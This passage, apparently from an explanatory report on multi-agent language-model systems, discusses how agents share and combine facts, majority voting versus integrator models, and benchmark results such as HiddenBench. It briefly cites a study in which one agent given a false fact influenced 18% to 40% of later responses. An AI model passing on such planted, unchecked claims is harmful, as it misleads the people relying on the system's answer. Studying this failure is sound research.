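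Agents must therefore combine facts correctly as well as disclose them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SILO-BENCH* that agents communicated actively but often failed to turn what they exchanged into a correct result. On the hardest tasks, no group of more than 50 agents succeeded.

A claim that only one agent makes is more likely to be a mistake when all agents see the same information, but in hidden-profile tasks it may be a fact that only that agent could know. Parulekar and colleagues' own method assumes the first case and weights each stated fact by the share of solutions that contain it. This is sensible when 12 solutions answer one question, and on tied votes it was right 8.6 points more often than a random choice. But in a hidden-profile task with 12 agents, a fact that only one could know would get a weight of 1/12, however important it was.

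A system can't safely accept every fact that only one agent reports, because a false one can spread. When Mazumder and colleagues gave one agent a false fact, it influenced 18% to 40% of the later responses, depending on the model. Other agents can't confirm a fact they have never seen, so the system has to check it against the document or database it came from.

### Choosing a method by task

When a program can check a short answer, the system needs an integrator only if every proposed answer fails, and the integrator's answer should go through the same check. Without a reliable check, it makes sense to keep a large majority's answer and use the integrator when the vote is close, because AggLM gained most in close votes.

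A plan with constraints needs more protection. Before the merge, each agent can list the plan's requirements and the source of each. The system can then take the best single plan as a base, have the integrator add what is missing, and check the result against the combined list. If two requirements conflict, as with the container images, someone with authority over the system should decide which applies. This procedure is still a proposal, as Mazumder and colleagues suggest testing whether explicitly restating constraints when messages merge helps.

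When different agents hold different facts, the simplest solution is to skip the debate and have a single capable model read all the facts, if privacy rules allow it and they fit in one prompt. On HiddenBench, single models given all the facts scored 80.7%, while groups with the facts divided among their members scored 30.1%. If the facts can't be combined this way, the designer should tell the agents that others lack their information and have them share facts and sources before proposing answers. The integrator should receive every distinct fact in its original wording, including those from agents that have left the discussion. In Gao's runs where an agent left without notice, the remaining group succeeded in 41 of 48 cases if that agent had explained its estimates, and in 20 of 48 if it had sent only numbers.
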